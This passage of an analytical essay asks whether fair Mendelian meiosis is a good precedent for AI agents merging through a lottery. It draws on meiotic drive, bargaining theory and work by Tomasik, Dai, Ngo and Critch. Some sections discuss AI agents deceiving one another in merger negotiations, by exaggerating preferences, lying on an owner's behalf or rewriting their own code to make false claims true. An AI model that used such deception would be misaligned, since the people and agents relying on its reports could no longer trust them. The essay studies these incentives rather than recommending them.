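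Unlinked genes are therefore bystanders with a weak incentive, whereas genes beside d are victims with a strong one. Veller calls them the parliament and the party, and asks which usually supplies the suppressor. Gene for gene, an unlinked suppressor is only 2δ times as likely to survive as a tightly linked one, or a tenth as likely in this example. But most genes are on other chromosomes. In a simplified genome with n chromosomes of equal size and no crossing over, unlinked genes supply most of the suppressors when

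n > 1 + 1/(2δ).

That means more than 11 chromosomes for the weak driver above, and more than 2 for a driver that takes three quarters of the gametes. Crossing over lowers these thresholds, and chromosomes of unequal size raise them. The harm that the driver causes, s, does not appear in the formula. This surprised Veller, since bystanders benefit from stopping a driver only because it harms the organism. The harm drops out because it raises the advantage of both kinds of suppressor in the same proportion.

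Some known suppressors reduce the fitness of the organisms that carry them. Suppression by bystanders also requires this reduction to be small. In the example, an unlinked suppressor cannot spread if it reduces its carrier's fitness by more than 0.125 percent, but one beside d can spread with a reduction of up to about 2.5 percent. If the reduction is between these two values, only the driver's victims can stop it. If it is larger, no suppressor spreads and the driver persists.

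Two agents that negotiate a merger have no uninvolved majority to police them. The genome has one because each gene has its own draw. While D and d compete for a place in the gamete, thousands of other genes have no stake in which of them gets in, but do lose if the organism suffers. In a merger by lottery, every agent is a candidate in the same draw, so inviting more agents does not create bystanders. Suppose ten agents agree to equal odds and one finds a way to raise its own from 10 to 19 percent. The other nine fall to 9 percent each, so they have good reason to object, but as victims, like the genes beside d, and not as bystanders.

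That may be enough, since victims have the stronger incentive. In the earlier example of tampering, keeping the draw fair would be worth up to 2.6 units to the thumbtack maker, and an agent does not have to wait for a lucky mutation. But fairness then depends on whether one agent can detect and block the other's tampering. A driver that overcomes its immediate rival is still exposed to suppressors from every other chromosome, whereas an agent that deceives its only partner faces no further opposition.

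### When selection abandons the even draw

Even on unlinked genes, selection favours whatever odds give an organism the fittest offspring, rather than fairness as such. In Eshel's model, those were even odds. Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, showed that the favoured odds change when they can differ between sperm and eggs.

Their argument concerns genes for which a mixed pair of alleles is best, such as the sickle-cell gene in places with malaria. There, people with two copies of the usual allele are vulnerable to malaria, people with two copies of the other have sickle-cell disease, and people with one of each largely escape both. If both parents have a mixed pair, fair meiosis gives a mixed pair to only half of their children. If sperm always carried one allele and eggs always carried the other, all the children would have a mixed pair.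 Úbeda and Haig call this scheme all-and-none segregation. If a mixed pair gives a fitness of 1 and a matched pair 0.8, the children's average fitness is 0.9 under fair meiosis and 1 under all-and-none segregation.

Eshel had excluded this possibility by assuming the same odds in both sexes. Úbeda and Haig reviewed the reported cases of drive and found none with equal odds in males and females. When they dropped the assumption, unlinked modifiers could invade a population with fair meiosis. The process ended in all-and-none segregation, which no unlinked modifier could displace.

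At least 57 species of flowering plants reproduce this way. In some evening primroses, one set of chromosomes goes into all the pollen and the other into all the eggs. Such plants usually fertilize themselves. In *Adaptive meiotic drive in selfing populations with heterozygote advantage*, Brud (2022) worked out when selection in self-fertilizing populations would favor departures from Mendel's law.

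In these plants, a fixed division has replaced the lottery. One allele goes into the pollen and the other into the eggs, so each still gets half of the places overall. This exception fits Slepnev's expectation that merging AIs would toss coins only when no deterministic arrangement served them better. It also counts against any suggestion that selection favours lotteries for their own sake.

Úbeda and Haig offer several possible reasons why fair meiosis is still so common. Unless it matters which parent an allele came from, a successful modifier has to raise an allele's odds in one sex while lowering them in the other, and selection for such a modifier is weak at first. A set of chromosomes that never passes through eggs may also accumulate changes that damage female functions, which could eventually lead to the species' extinction. Finally, drive in males usually destroys sperm, so selection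 on unlinked genes may favour fair meiosis in males because it protects fertility.

They concluded that biologists do not fully understand what keeps meiosis fair in most organisms. This is a problem for the precedent, because advocates rely on the long success of fair meiosis and need to know which conditions produced it before they can check whether a merger of AI agents would meet them.

### Odds that follow power

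Meiosis normally gives rival alleles even odds, even if one could take more than half the gametes. These odds can be far from what the alleles would agree to, as Okasha's example of a driving allele shows. In an Aa organism that makes 9 gametes, A can take 6, which leaves 3 for a. Suppose that A's drive causes all the harm, so that stopping it would bring the output back to 10, and that the two alleles could negotiate over the odds. Without a deal they would get 6 and 3, so a settlement would give them one more gamete to share. If they split it equally, A would get 6.5 and a would get 3.5, which amounts to a draw weighted 65 to 35. A would refuse an even draw because it would get only 5. Suppressors elsewhere in the genome impose the even draw without any such negotiation.

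In 1982 the biologist Graham Bell suggested that most genomes might be full of drivers, and that the usual even ratios might reflect a near-perfect balance between them. Meiosis would then be closer to a bargain, because the even odds would result from the rivals' equal strength. Most biologists instead accept the explanation that Leigh and Eshel developed, in which the rivals' strength does not determine the odds.

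AI agents would be in the position of the imaginary negotiating alleles. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that when groups with different values settle instead of fighting, each side's share will roughly match its chance of winning. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who reached a similar conclusion about states deciding whether to go to war. Tomasik acknowledges that this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way around it and sums up the position as "might makes right". He adds that future power counts too, comparing a small movement that expects to grow to a start-up whose founders might do better not to sell early.

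Suppose the paperclip maker has a 70 percent chance of winning a war against the thumbtack maker, and the war would destroy 1 of the 10 units of resources at stake. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 units to the paperclip maker and 2.7 to the thumbtack maker. A lottery with even odds is worth 5 units to each, so the paperclip maker has reason to refuse it. Both would gain from any lottery that gave the paperclip maker a chance of winning between 63 and 73 percent. The paperclip maker would accept even odds only if a war would destroy at least two sevenths of the resources, or about 29 percent.

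Unequal odds would still align the two agents, but to set them, the agents have to agree on how likely each is to win a conflict. Meiosis requires no such estimate, because selection on unlinked genes pulls the odds back towards one half. Suppose the paperclip maker puts its chances at 70 percent and the thumbtack maker puts its own at 45. By their own estimates, their fallbacks are worth 6.3 and 4.05 units, which add up to 10.35. The successor will have only 10, so no draw can satisfy both. Tomasik raises this difficulty for fighting animals, and adds that each side may have an incentive to mislead the other about its strength.

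### Whether selection and agreement can converge

Advocates can answer that selection sometimes produces what bargainers would have chosen. The philosopher Brian Skyrms made a similar argument in *Sex and Justice* (1994), using a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Demands that earn more become more common without any deliberation by the players. Once nearly everyone demands half, a player who demands a third gets only a third, and a player who demands two thirds gets nothing, so equal division persists. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Natural Justice* (2006), likewise tried to place the choice behind Harsanyi's and Rawls's veil in an evolutionary setting.

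The same game can also settle into a worse outcome. Suppose half the population demands a third and the other half demands two thirds. The modest players always get a third. The greedy ones get two thirds against a modest player and nothing against each other, which also averages a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players, so averages a quarter. Equal division would give everyone more, but it can spread only if enough players adopt it at once or if those who demand half tend to meet each other. Players who could talk could easily agree to switch together.

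Tomasik imagines a similar case in animals, with two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows. They could take 50 each and avoid the injuries. He only guesses at why such settlements are not more common. One guess is that evolution has trouble producing animals that can estimate their chances accurately without a fight.

Skyrms's players are also equals, so the even split among them does not show that selection would reproduce a bargain between a strong party and a weak one. His model is not about meiosis either, and Okasha remarks that the veils of ignorance in Skyrms's and Binmore's work have nothing in particular to do with Mendelian genetics. Their models support the general claim that fairness can evolve without agreement, but they do not make fair meiosis evidence about what unequal agents would agree to.

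Another reply is that selection shapes AI agents as well. Developers train models by strengthening behaviour that scores well, and customers keep the agents that serve them best. These pressures could influence what an agent wants and how it bargains long before it considers a merger. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) combines selection and rational choice in one model. Each individual has a degree of altruism, from purely selfish to purely altruistic, that affects how it values the payoffs of a game. It plays rationally according to those values, while selection acts on its degree of altruism.

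Selection might also favour deliberation itself. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that an agent that needs a separate rule for every kind of encounter may be penalised more for complexity than one that consistently pursues a single utility function, which can include concern for others. If so, a sharp contrast between evolved genes and rational agents is too simple, because agents can deliberate with preferences that selection gave them.

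Whether those preferences would favour a fair draw depends on who does the selecting. A company that runs thousands of agents and does not mind whose goals prevail loses when they waste resources on conflict. It would tend to keep agents that settle disputes with little waste, perhaps by lottery, and its position would resemble that of the unlinked genes. A customer who picks the agent that gets them the most rewards the one that skews the odds, much as selection rewards a driver when nothing suppresses it. Training can also push in either direction, depending on whether developers score an agent on its own results or the group's. Fair meiosis gives some reason to expect fair draws where the selecting party benefits from the agents' combined results and is indifferent to which agent wins, but none where each agent answers to its own customer.

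## What agents that look ahead do with a lottery

Unlike an allele at meiosis, an AI agent can estimate how it will fare in a lottery before agreeing to it, and that estimate may change the terms it will accept. Sometimes this knowledge makes a lottery necessary. In other cases, the agents find an option they both prefer and don't hold the lottery.

### An easy goal and a hard one

Suppose the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker each have one project. A successor with their pooled resources could attempt only one of the two. The paperclip project would succeed with probability 0.9 and the thumbtack project with probability 0.3. Success is worth 1 to the project's owner and 0 to the other agent.

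A successor that gives the two goals equal weight compares ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 with ½ × 0.3 = 0.15, so it always pursues paperclips. The paperclip maker then has a 0.9 chance of success and the thumbtack maker has none. A merger by lottery with even odds gives them chances of 0.45 and 0.15, respectively.

Now suppose the agents must agree on terms before they learn whose project is easy, and each thinks there is an even chance that the easy project is its own. The last column of the table averages the two columns before it.

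| Terms | Owner of the easy goal | Owner of the hard goal | Either agent, before it knows which it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor with equal weights | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Draw with odds of 1:3 against the easy goal | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Before they know which project is easy, both agents prefer the weighted-sum merger. It already gives each an even chance of winning, since either project may turn out to be the easy one, and it always puts the resources where they are most likely to succeed. A coin toss would waste the resources on the hard project half the time.

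Once the agents know the probabilities, the thumbtack maker will refuse the weighted sum, which gives it nothing. An even draw would at least give it a 0.15 chance of success. If it insisted on the same chance as the paperclip maker, the draw would have to favour thumbtacks by three to one, because ¼ × 0.9 = ¾ × 0.3 = 0.225. Each step towards equality lowers the chance that either project succeeds, from 0.9 with the weighted sum to 0.6 with the even draw and 0.45 with the three-to-one draw.

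Fair meiosis resembles the even draw because it gives two alleles the same chance of entering a gamete and does nothing to make up for an allele's gametes doing badly afterwards. The even draw is also easier to agree on if the agent with the easy goal has a good fallback. For example, if the paperclip maker could succeed with probability 0.4 on its own and the thumbtack maker with probability 0.1, both would gain from an even draw, but the paperclip maker would reject the 1:3 draw.

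An agent can prefer the weighted sum even if it has some idea which project is the easy one. Let r be the probability it assigns to its own project being the easy one. The weighted sum is then worth 0.9r to it, and the even draw is worth 0.45r + 0.15(1 − r). The weighted sum is better whenever r is above one quarter, so an agent may still prefer it when it suspects its project is the hard one.

The thumbtack maker would be more cautious if it thought the paperclip maker had investigated. A paperclip maker that has secretly found its project to be easy will press for the weighted sum, so the thumbtack maker should treat that pressure as bad news about its own project. Agents that want to benefit from their ignorance would have to merge before either can investigate.

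This changes the role of ignorance in the argument for the precedent. In Okasha's account of meiosis, the draw makes each allele's future uncertain, and that uncertainty aligns their interests. Agents that are already uncertain about whose goal is easier can agree without a draw, and they need one only after they have learned enough to disagree.

### Dai's merger and the replies

The staple maker in Dai's example is in the thumbtack maker's position, although its prospects are only slightly worse than its partner's. Dai says the staple maker would refuse a weighted-sum merger "if these success probabilities were known before the merger", and the refusal depends on that condition.

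Dai's message later came up in a LessWrong discussion, where one reader recalled thinking of an obvious solution, a trusted coin flip before the new AI is built. Another questioned Dai's remark that the AI with the harder goal should accept only a nearly 50 percent chance of success, and suggested that the threshold depends on how likely each AI is to win a war.

A further reply reintroduced uncertainty about which goal would be easier. An AI with a 30 percent chance of success before the merger needs a slightly better chance afterwards, and a weighted-sum successor will choose its goal only if that goal has the better prospects. The AI's decision therefore depends on how likely its goal is to come out ahead. Suppose the chosen goal will succeed about 80 percent of the time. A staple maker with a 30 percent fallback should then accept the merger without a coin toss if it thinks staples have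 more than a 37.5 percent chance of being the easier goal, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. The coin toss is meant for the case Dai described, in which the AIs have already compared their prospects.

### Why the toss comes first

The agents might prefer to build the successor first and leave the toss to it. Suppose they give it equal weights and let it choose whether to toss. It values the paperclip project at 0.45 and the thumbtack project at 0.15, so it values an even toss between them at 0.30. It will therefore skip the toss and pursue paperclips.

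Changing the numbers doesn't help, since a toss is never worth more to the successor than the better of its two results. At most, the agents can make the successor indifferent to tossing a coin. Weights of ¼ on paperclips and ¾ on thumbtacks make each project worth 0.225 to it, so it still has no reason to toss. If it later raised its estimate for the paperclip project from 0.90 to 0.91, that project would be worth 0.2275 and the successor would again skip the toss.

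The AI researcher Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, sees such difficulties as evidence against expected utility as a general theory of agents. In his example, Alice and Bob both value cake linearly and want to merge. As in the game of dividing a dollar, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities would either give one of them all the cake or be indifferent to how it is divided. They could toss a coin for the cake, but Ngo objects that the pair would then not be acting as an expected-utility maximizer, and that the loser would have a strong incentive to break the deal.

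Ngo's broader complaint is that nothing in the successor protects Alice's and Bob's interests separately. This makes a merger risky if they can't foresee every decision the successor will face. He suggests that agents bargain over a decision procedure and choose one that each party does best by following honestly. For example, Alice could cut a cake and Bob could choose a piece. This procedure would not help the owners of two projects when only one can go ahead.

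One commenter replied that Ngo had not taken linear values seriously. If Alice's values are linear, she would gladly trade her cake for a 50 percent chance of slightly more than twice as much. Suppose all the resources would make 12 cakes for one of them or 10 for the other, and neither knows in advance whose cakes will need fewer resources. If they split the resources equally, one gets 6 cakes and the other 5, so each expects 5.5. If they build a successor that gives everything to the one whose cakes need fewer resources, it makes 12, so each expects 6. They therefore have good reason to build this "indifferent" successor, just as the two project owners did before they knew whose goal was easy. Ngo agreed, but said that the approach breaks down once the bargaining is even slightly less idealized.

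Slepnev objected that a maximizer, chosen by coin toss where necessary, can reach any result on the Pareto frontier. Ngo answered that agents can only make the mergers they can construct. Often the only way to get a fully consistent successor is to give one party so much power that the other has to trust it. Each may prefer to keep some control and accept the resulting waste, as countries accept the inefficiencies of democratic competition.

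Another reader asked Slepnev why the agents would use a toss, when an agent maximizing a weighted sum with the right weights is indifferent along the whole flat stretch. He replied that the successor may be indifferent but the bargainers are not, because he cares a great deal whether he or Bob gets everything. In Slepnev's version, the new AI tosses a weighted coin when it starts running, then maximizes whichever goal wins. The toss can therefore come after construction, provided the program carries it out before the AI starts to maximize anything, because until then the AI can't prefer to skip it.

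Scott Garrabrant, whose work Ngo cites, takes a more radical approach and gives up the independence axiom, which rules out a preference for the toss. The axiom says that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not change which of them an agent prefers. In Garrabrant's example, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob feels more strongly, so if those were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which would suit him very well. Because that chance already favours Bob, they agree to move to Atlanta if the offer falls through, and they keep to the agreement if it does.

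Some readers thought Garrabrant had described a rule for joint decisions and mislabelled it as a preference. One added that Alice and Bob would do better to move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice, though Garrabrant had assumed that adequate compensation was impossible.

If AI agents reasoned like this couple, they could build a successor that kept to an agreed toss because it cared about fairness. They might also need the toss less often. A thumbtack maker that learned its project was the hard one could still accept the weighted sum, because it would have agreed to those terms before it knew. So foresight creates a need for the lottery only among agents that judge the terms by what they know now.

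### A draw that agents trade away

In 2010, a LessWrong commenter proposed a lottery as a way for one AI to represent a group of people. The usual suggestion, averaging everyone's utility functions, requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's. To avoid this, the commenter suggested creating one AI per member, each with that member's utility function. At a set time, a random draw would select one of them to take over the universe. Until then, the AIs would negotiate, with help enforcing any agreements.

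The proposer expected the AIs to reach an agreement that made the draw irrelevant. If they fail to agree, each has a 1 in N chance of getting everything. They can look for a plan they all prefer to that gamble, and whichever AI wins the draw will then carry it out.

Tomasik shows how such a plan could exist. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, racing animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, for control of the first artificial general intelligence. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. Complete victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so each expects 50 from the race.

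The ecologists may value large, majestic animals and species diversity more than vast numbers of termites and cockroaches. The welfarists could therefore eliminate 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. They could also supply robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. If this is worth 60 to each side, both will prefer it to a lottery with an expected value of 50.

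The two sides in Tomasik's example are deciding whether to race, but the arithmetic is the same if their fallback is an even lottery. They would agree on the compromise and have no reason to hold the lottery, except to decide which AI carries out the compromise. The lottery would still affect the terms, since neither side would accept less than 50.

Some agents would go ahead with the gamble. Tomasik considers an agent that wants to build a single happy brain and values that brain in proportion to the square of its size. It would prefer an even chance of getting all the available matter to a guarantee of half. He thinks such agents are rare. He also notes that some people refuse to give up a sacred value for money, and that offering them money makes them less willing to compromise, but they may trade one sacred value for another.

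The owners of the easy and hard projects would also keep the draw. An even draw gives them chances of 0.45 and 0.15, and because the successor can attempt only one project, changing the odds to help one owner would hurt the other. If a new plan let the successor work on both projects, with chances of 0.6 and 0.2, the owners would switch to it at once.

Rival alleles can't make such a switch. A gamete has room for only one of them, and neither can give up this gamete in exchange for the next, so the draw takes place every time. In some evening primroses, one set of chromosomes goes into pollen and the other into eggs, but even that division came from selection rather than bargaining. Because the long record of fair meiosis consists of draws that took place, it is more relevant to agents with nothing to trade than to agents that would use a lottery mainly as a starting point for negotiation.

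Several readers of the 2010 proposal doubted that it would get that far. One said that powerful members of the group would ridicule a scheme that gave everyone the same chance. The proposer answered that the odds could be unequal, since the main idea was to combine preferences through supervised bargaining. Another worry was that an AI might threaten to do something terrible unless the others made concessions. The proposer suggested limiting each AI's utility function so that no outcome counted as worse than the draw. Threats would then have no effect on the AI, but it would also be indifferent between holding the draw and a catastrophe.

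### Exaggerated preferences

The proposal also gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want. One reader gave the example of someone who wants 6 units of a good, X. That person could program their AI to want 12, then let it "back off" to 6 in return for concessions on another good, Y, from AIs that don't care much about X.

The proposer admitted that this was a problem, but said it was a standard one in bargaining theory, and that AIs would need a solution anyway before they could negotiate with each other. Another commenter thought that if the AIs could not read each other's minds, an owner would have no reason to give its AI false goals, because a capable AI could deceive the others more effectively by lying in the negotiations. Neither answer removes the incentive to deceive, since the first leaves the problem to bargaining theory and the second has the AI lie on its owner's behalf.

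The incentive comes from the negotiations, not the draw. If the AIs simply drew lots and the winner did as it pleased, the person who wanted 6 units would gain nothing by programming an AI to want 12, because that AI would get 12 if it won.

Likewise, neither agent can improve its chances in an even draw by lying about its project, because the odds don't depend on anything the agents report. If the successor instead gave the two agents' values equal weight, the thumbtack maker could claim that success was worth 4 to it instead of 1. The successor would then value the thumbtack project at ½ × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6, more than the 0.45 it assigns to paperclips, and would pursue thumbtacks. If the draw were designed to equalize the chances of success, the paperclip maker would have reason to understate its project's chance. If it persuaded the thumbtack maker that this chance was also only 0.3, the odds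 would be even, and its real chance of success would rise from 0.225 to 0.45.

Meiosis is a better model for a lottery with fixed odds than for negotiation, because its odds don't depend on the merits of the alleles. AI agents that can't check each other's claims might choose an even draw because those claims can't change the odds, even when they know that a better-informed arrangement would waste less.

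People disagree about whether they could check. In the discussion of his argument, Ngo described an agent that demands extra cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. Inspecting the agent's code may not expose the lie, because the agent could rewrite itself to make the claim true. One reply was that the parties should base the merger on each agent's original goals, which they might infer from records of its training. Ngo doubted that this would be easy, since an agent that is better at detecting deception is likely to face one that is better at deceiving.

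### Agents that disagree about the facts

So far the agents have agreed on the probabilities once they knew them, but in the other example from Dai's message they never agree. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, which would otherwise buy something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3 units to each AI. Each AI is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

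Each AI on its own would try its guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. Dai earlier suggested that a merged AI should average the originals' beliefs as well as their goals. An AI built this way would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from a try, and leave the safe alone. The two AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found a better way to combine agents with different beliefs. Two players, such as people, companies or states, build a machine that will make a series of observations and decisions for both of them. Each player judges the machine's possible policies by its own beliefs. Critch asked which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other.

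Such a machine does not average the players' beliefs. It uses Alice's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves Alice, and Bob's to estimate how well it serves Bob. It also changes their priorities as it learns. If their initial weights are w₁ and w₂, then after a series of observations their priorities are in the ratio

w₁ × (the probability Alice gave those observations) : w₂ × (the probability Bob gave them).

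Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave some event a probability of 0.8 while Bob gave it 0.4. If the event happens, the machine gives Alice's goals twice the priority of Bob's. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, so Bob's goals get three times the priority of Alice's. When the players share the same beliefs, the ratio never changes and Critch's rule becomes the ordinary weighted sum.

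The rule works like a bet. Critch illustrates it with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. By their own estimates, each can then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake and 15 from a fair coin toss for all of it.

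No fixed weights produce this result. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever colour it sees, and if her weight is above two thirds, it gives Alice the whole cake. Between these values, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions, but Critch shows that choosing between them can't give both Alice and Bob 27 either.

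The same idea also works for the merger over the safe, provided the contents can serve either AI's goals. The successor tries both combinations and uses the contents for the AI whose guess was right. Each AI again expects 2.7 from its dollar, so neither loses by merging.

It also makes the weighted sum more attractive to the owners of the two projects if both are optimists. Suppose each is 80 percent sure that its own project is the easy one. A successor that finds out which project is easy and pursues it is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to each owner, while an even draw is worth 0.39. Disagreement about what the successor will discover can therefore make both sides keener to merge, whereas disagreement about who would win a war can prevent a merger, because both sides may demand more than half.

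Meiosis contains nothing like this bet, because alleles have no beliefs. The bet may look like a lottery to an outsider who does not know what the machine will observe, but each player accepts it because that player thinks the odds are in its favour, and a fair coin can't give both players that reason.

Critch's result depends on the demanding assumption that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks Bob is confident because he has seen something she hasn't, she should change her estimate before betting against him, and might give up some control of the machine in exchange for his information. Alice also has a reason to exaggerate how good her fallback is, so that Bob will offer her a higher initial weight. Critch leaves both problems for later work.

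The result also doesn't eliminate ordinary lotteries, because Critch's proof assumes that the machine can generate a random number at the start and use it to choose permanently between two policies. Where the frontier has a flat stretch, the weights alone may not determine which point on it is chosen, and some of those points may be worse for one player than its fallback. Critch suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that the frontier is curved.

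Suppose, for example, that agents dividing a dollar each subtract a tiny multiple of the square of their share from their utility. With equal weights, the successor then prefers an even split, so nobody has to toss a coin. But this works only because the dollar can be split. When the successor must choose between two projects that share the same resources and either succeed or fail, there is no intermediate outcome for the adjustment to favour. If the projects' owners agree on the odds of success and have nothing else to trade, they will still need a lottery.

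## One draw or many, and a common measure of value

Okasha's account of fair meiosis depends on many independent draws and a common measure of what each side gains, and merging AI agents may lack both.

### Separate coins and shared coins

In that account, the value of a draw to an allele is the number of copies it can expect. Okasha gives a biological reason for this. Selection favours the highest expected number of copies if the population is very large and chance affects each organism independently. Meiosis meets the independence condition, because knowing which alleles one Aa organism passed on doesn't help us predict which ones another will pass on.

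If 10,000 Aa organisms each leave two successful gametes, the expected number of those 20,000 gametes carrying allele A is 10,000, however many coin flips decide the outcome. The number of flips does change the standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically falls from 10,000.

| Coins tossed | Expected copies of A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One for each gamete | 10,000 | 71 |
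| One for each organism | 10,000 | 100 |
| One for the whole population | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If a coin is tossed for each gamete, as in meiosis, A nearly always gets between 9,800 and 10,200 copies. Tossing one coin for each organism, which puts the same allele into both gametes, is hardly riskier. Okasha does not know why that arrangement didn't evolve, since it would align the alleles just as well. Separate tosses may be the simplest mechanism, or their independence may have some advantage of its own.

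A merger by lottery is like tossing a single coin for the whole population. Allele A would get 20,000 copies or none, and if it got none, there would be no Aa organisms left for another draw. Both sides would still want the prize to be as large as possible. But Okasha's reason for valuing an even draw at exactly half the prize no longer applies. An agent has to know what the draw is worth to compare it with a split or with its fallback.

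### What selection favours when risk is shared

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) compares two types of organism. The safe type always leaves 5 offspring. The risky type leaves 1 or 9 with equal probability, so it also averages 5. If a separate coin toss determines the number for each risky organism and the population is large, the two types do equally well. If one toss determines it for all of them, as a harsh winter might, the safe type eventually takes over.

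This happens because reproduction multiplies. Over ten generations, five good and five bad, one risky organism would have 9⁵ × 1⁵ = 59,049 descendants, while a safe one would have 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million. The relevant average is the geometric mean, which for two equally likely results is the square root of their product. The risky type's geometric mean is 3 and the safe type's is 5. The expected number of risky organisms still equals the number of safe ones, but only because of a few very lucky runs.

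In 1977 the biologist John Gillespie found approximate formulas for independent and shared risk. Selection acts as if it reduced a type's average output by a penalty based on the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When risk is independent, the penalty is the variance divided by the size of the population. When risk is shared, it is half the variance, however large the population. In a population of 10,000 organisms, the penalty for the same variance is therefore 5,000 times as large if they share the risk.

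A population can reduce the effect of a shared risk by exposing only some of its members to it. In an example from *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021), organisms can have 2 offspring for certain or take a gamble that gives everyone who takes it either 1 or 5. The population grows fastest if one third play safe and two thirds gamble. The average is then 4 offspring in a good generation and 4/3 in a bad one, with a geometric mean of 2.31, compared with 2.24 if everyone gambles and 2 if nobody does. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines as accepting a lower ordinary average for a higher geometric mean.

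The penalty on shared risk disappears in models where organisms reproduce continuously and their birth and death rates don't depend on age, as Heller and Robson (2020) note in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*. The geometric mean also doesn't determine which populations survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations whose growth rate varied at random. In one set of runs they held the geometric mean at 0.95, and more populations lasted 100 generations when the growth rate varied more. They concluded that the best strategy probably depends on the timescale.

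The usual arguments for both averages rely on repetition. The ordinary average matters when many organisms draw separately, and the geometric mean matters when a lineage draws repeatedly. A one-time merger involves neither kind of repetition, so an agent can't use these results from biology to work out what the draw is worth.

### Pricing a single gamble

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two kinds of argument for maximizing expected utility. The first is that the policy gives good results over many choices. The second doesn't depend on repeated choices. It uses representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function.

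The theorems apply to a single choice because they derive the utility function from the agent's preferences among gambles. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed tenth of the universe and a 50% chance of getting all of it, with nothing otherwise. If nothing has a utility of 0 and everything has a utility of 1, then a tenth has a utility of one half. These utilities already reflect the agent's reluctance to gamble, so the agent has no reason to discount the draw further because it happens only once.

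The economist Maurice Allais disagreed. In Okasha's account, Allais held that an agent could value money linearly and still dislike risk for its own sake, and so consider the spread of the possible utilities as well as their average. Okasha points out that Gillespie's penalty has the same form. Most defenders of the orthodox theory thought Allais had misunderstood what a utility function is. For a merger, the dispute matters most when an agent's value is linear in its share. On the orthodox view, such an agent is indifferent between half the resources and a 50% chance of getting all of them, but an agent of the kind Allais described might insist on the half.

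Some philosophers argue that a cautious agent should set aside its caution because it will face many gambles in its life. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* tests this argument with a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. Suppose an agent's utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the number cured. If it faces the choice once, it prefers the certain cure, which has an expected utility of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the gamble. If it must choose one policy for 10,000 independent repetitions, it prefers the gamble, by 9.22 to 9.21.

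But Wilkinson finds that cautious agents can still depart from expected value when the stakes are especially high, when the options have equal expected value, or near the end of the agent's life. A merger by lottery could meet all three conditions. The agents stake everything they own, an even draw and an even split give the same expected share, and the original agents may make no decisions afterward.

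### When agents would want a draw at all

Agents with divisible resources can split them or hold a single draw for all of them. They can also divide the resources into 100 equal lots and toss a separate coin for each, which is between the two and closer to meiosis. The table adds this option to the earlier comparison of an even split and a single draw.

| Value of a share x | Even split | 100 draws, one per lot | One draw for everything |
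|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 if x is at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Only the agents in the last two rows gain from a draw, and they need a single draw. A hundred separate tosses would usually leave each with about half the resources, so two agents that each need 60 percent would both fail about 94 percent of the time.

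In meiosis, separate draws suit an allele because its copies add up, and it loses nothing by winning about half the draws. But the agents with the best reason to hold a lottery would lose most of its benefit if they used separate draws. Agents also have the option of a split, which alleles never have.

The agents may also differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose the thumbtack maker is cautious and values the square root of its share, while the paperclip maker values the square of its share. An even draw for everything is worth 0.5 to each. If the thumbtack maker instead takes a quarter for certain, it still gets 0.5, and the other three quarters are worth 0.56 to the paperclip maker. A different lottery is slightly better for the paperclip maker. It gives the thumbtack maker everything with probability one quarter and a one-ninth share otherwise, so the thumbtack maker never ends up with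 nothing. This lottery is worth 0.5 to the thumbtack maker and 0.59 to the paperclip maker.

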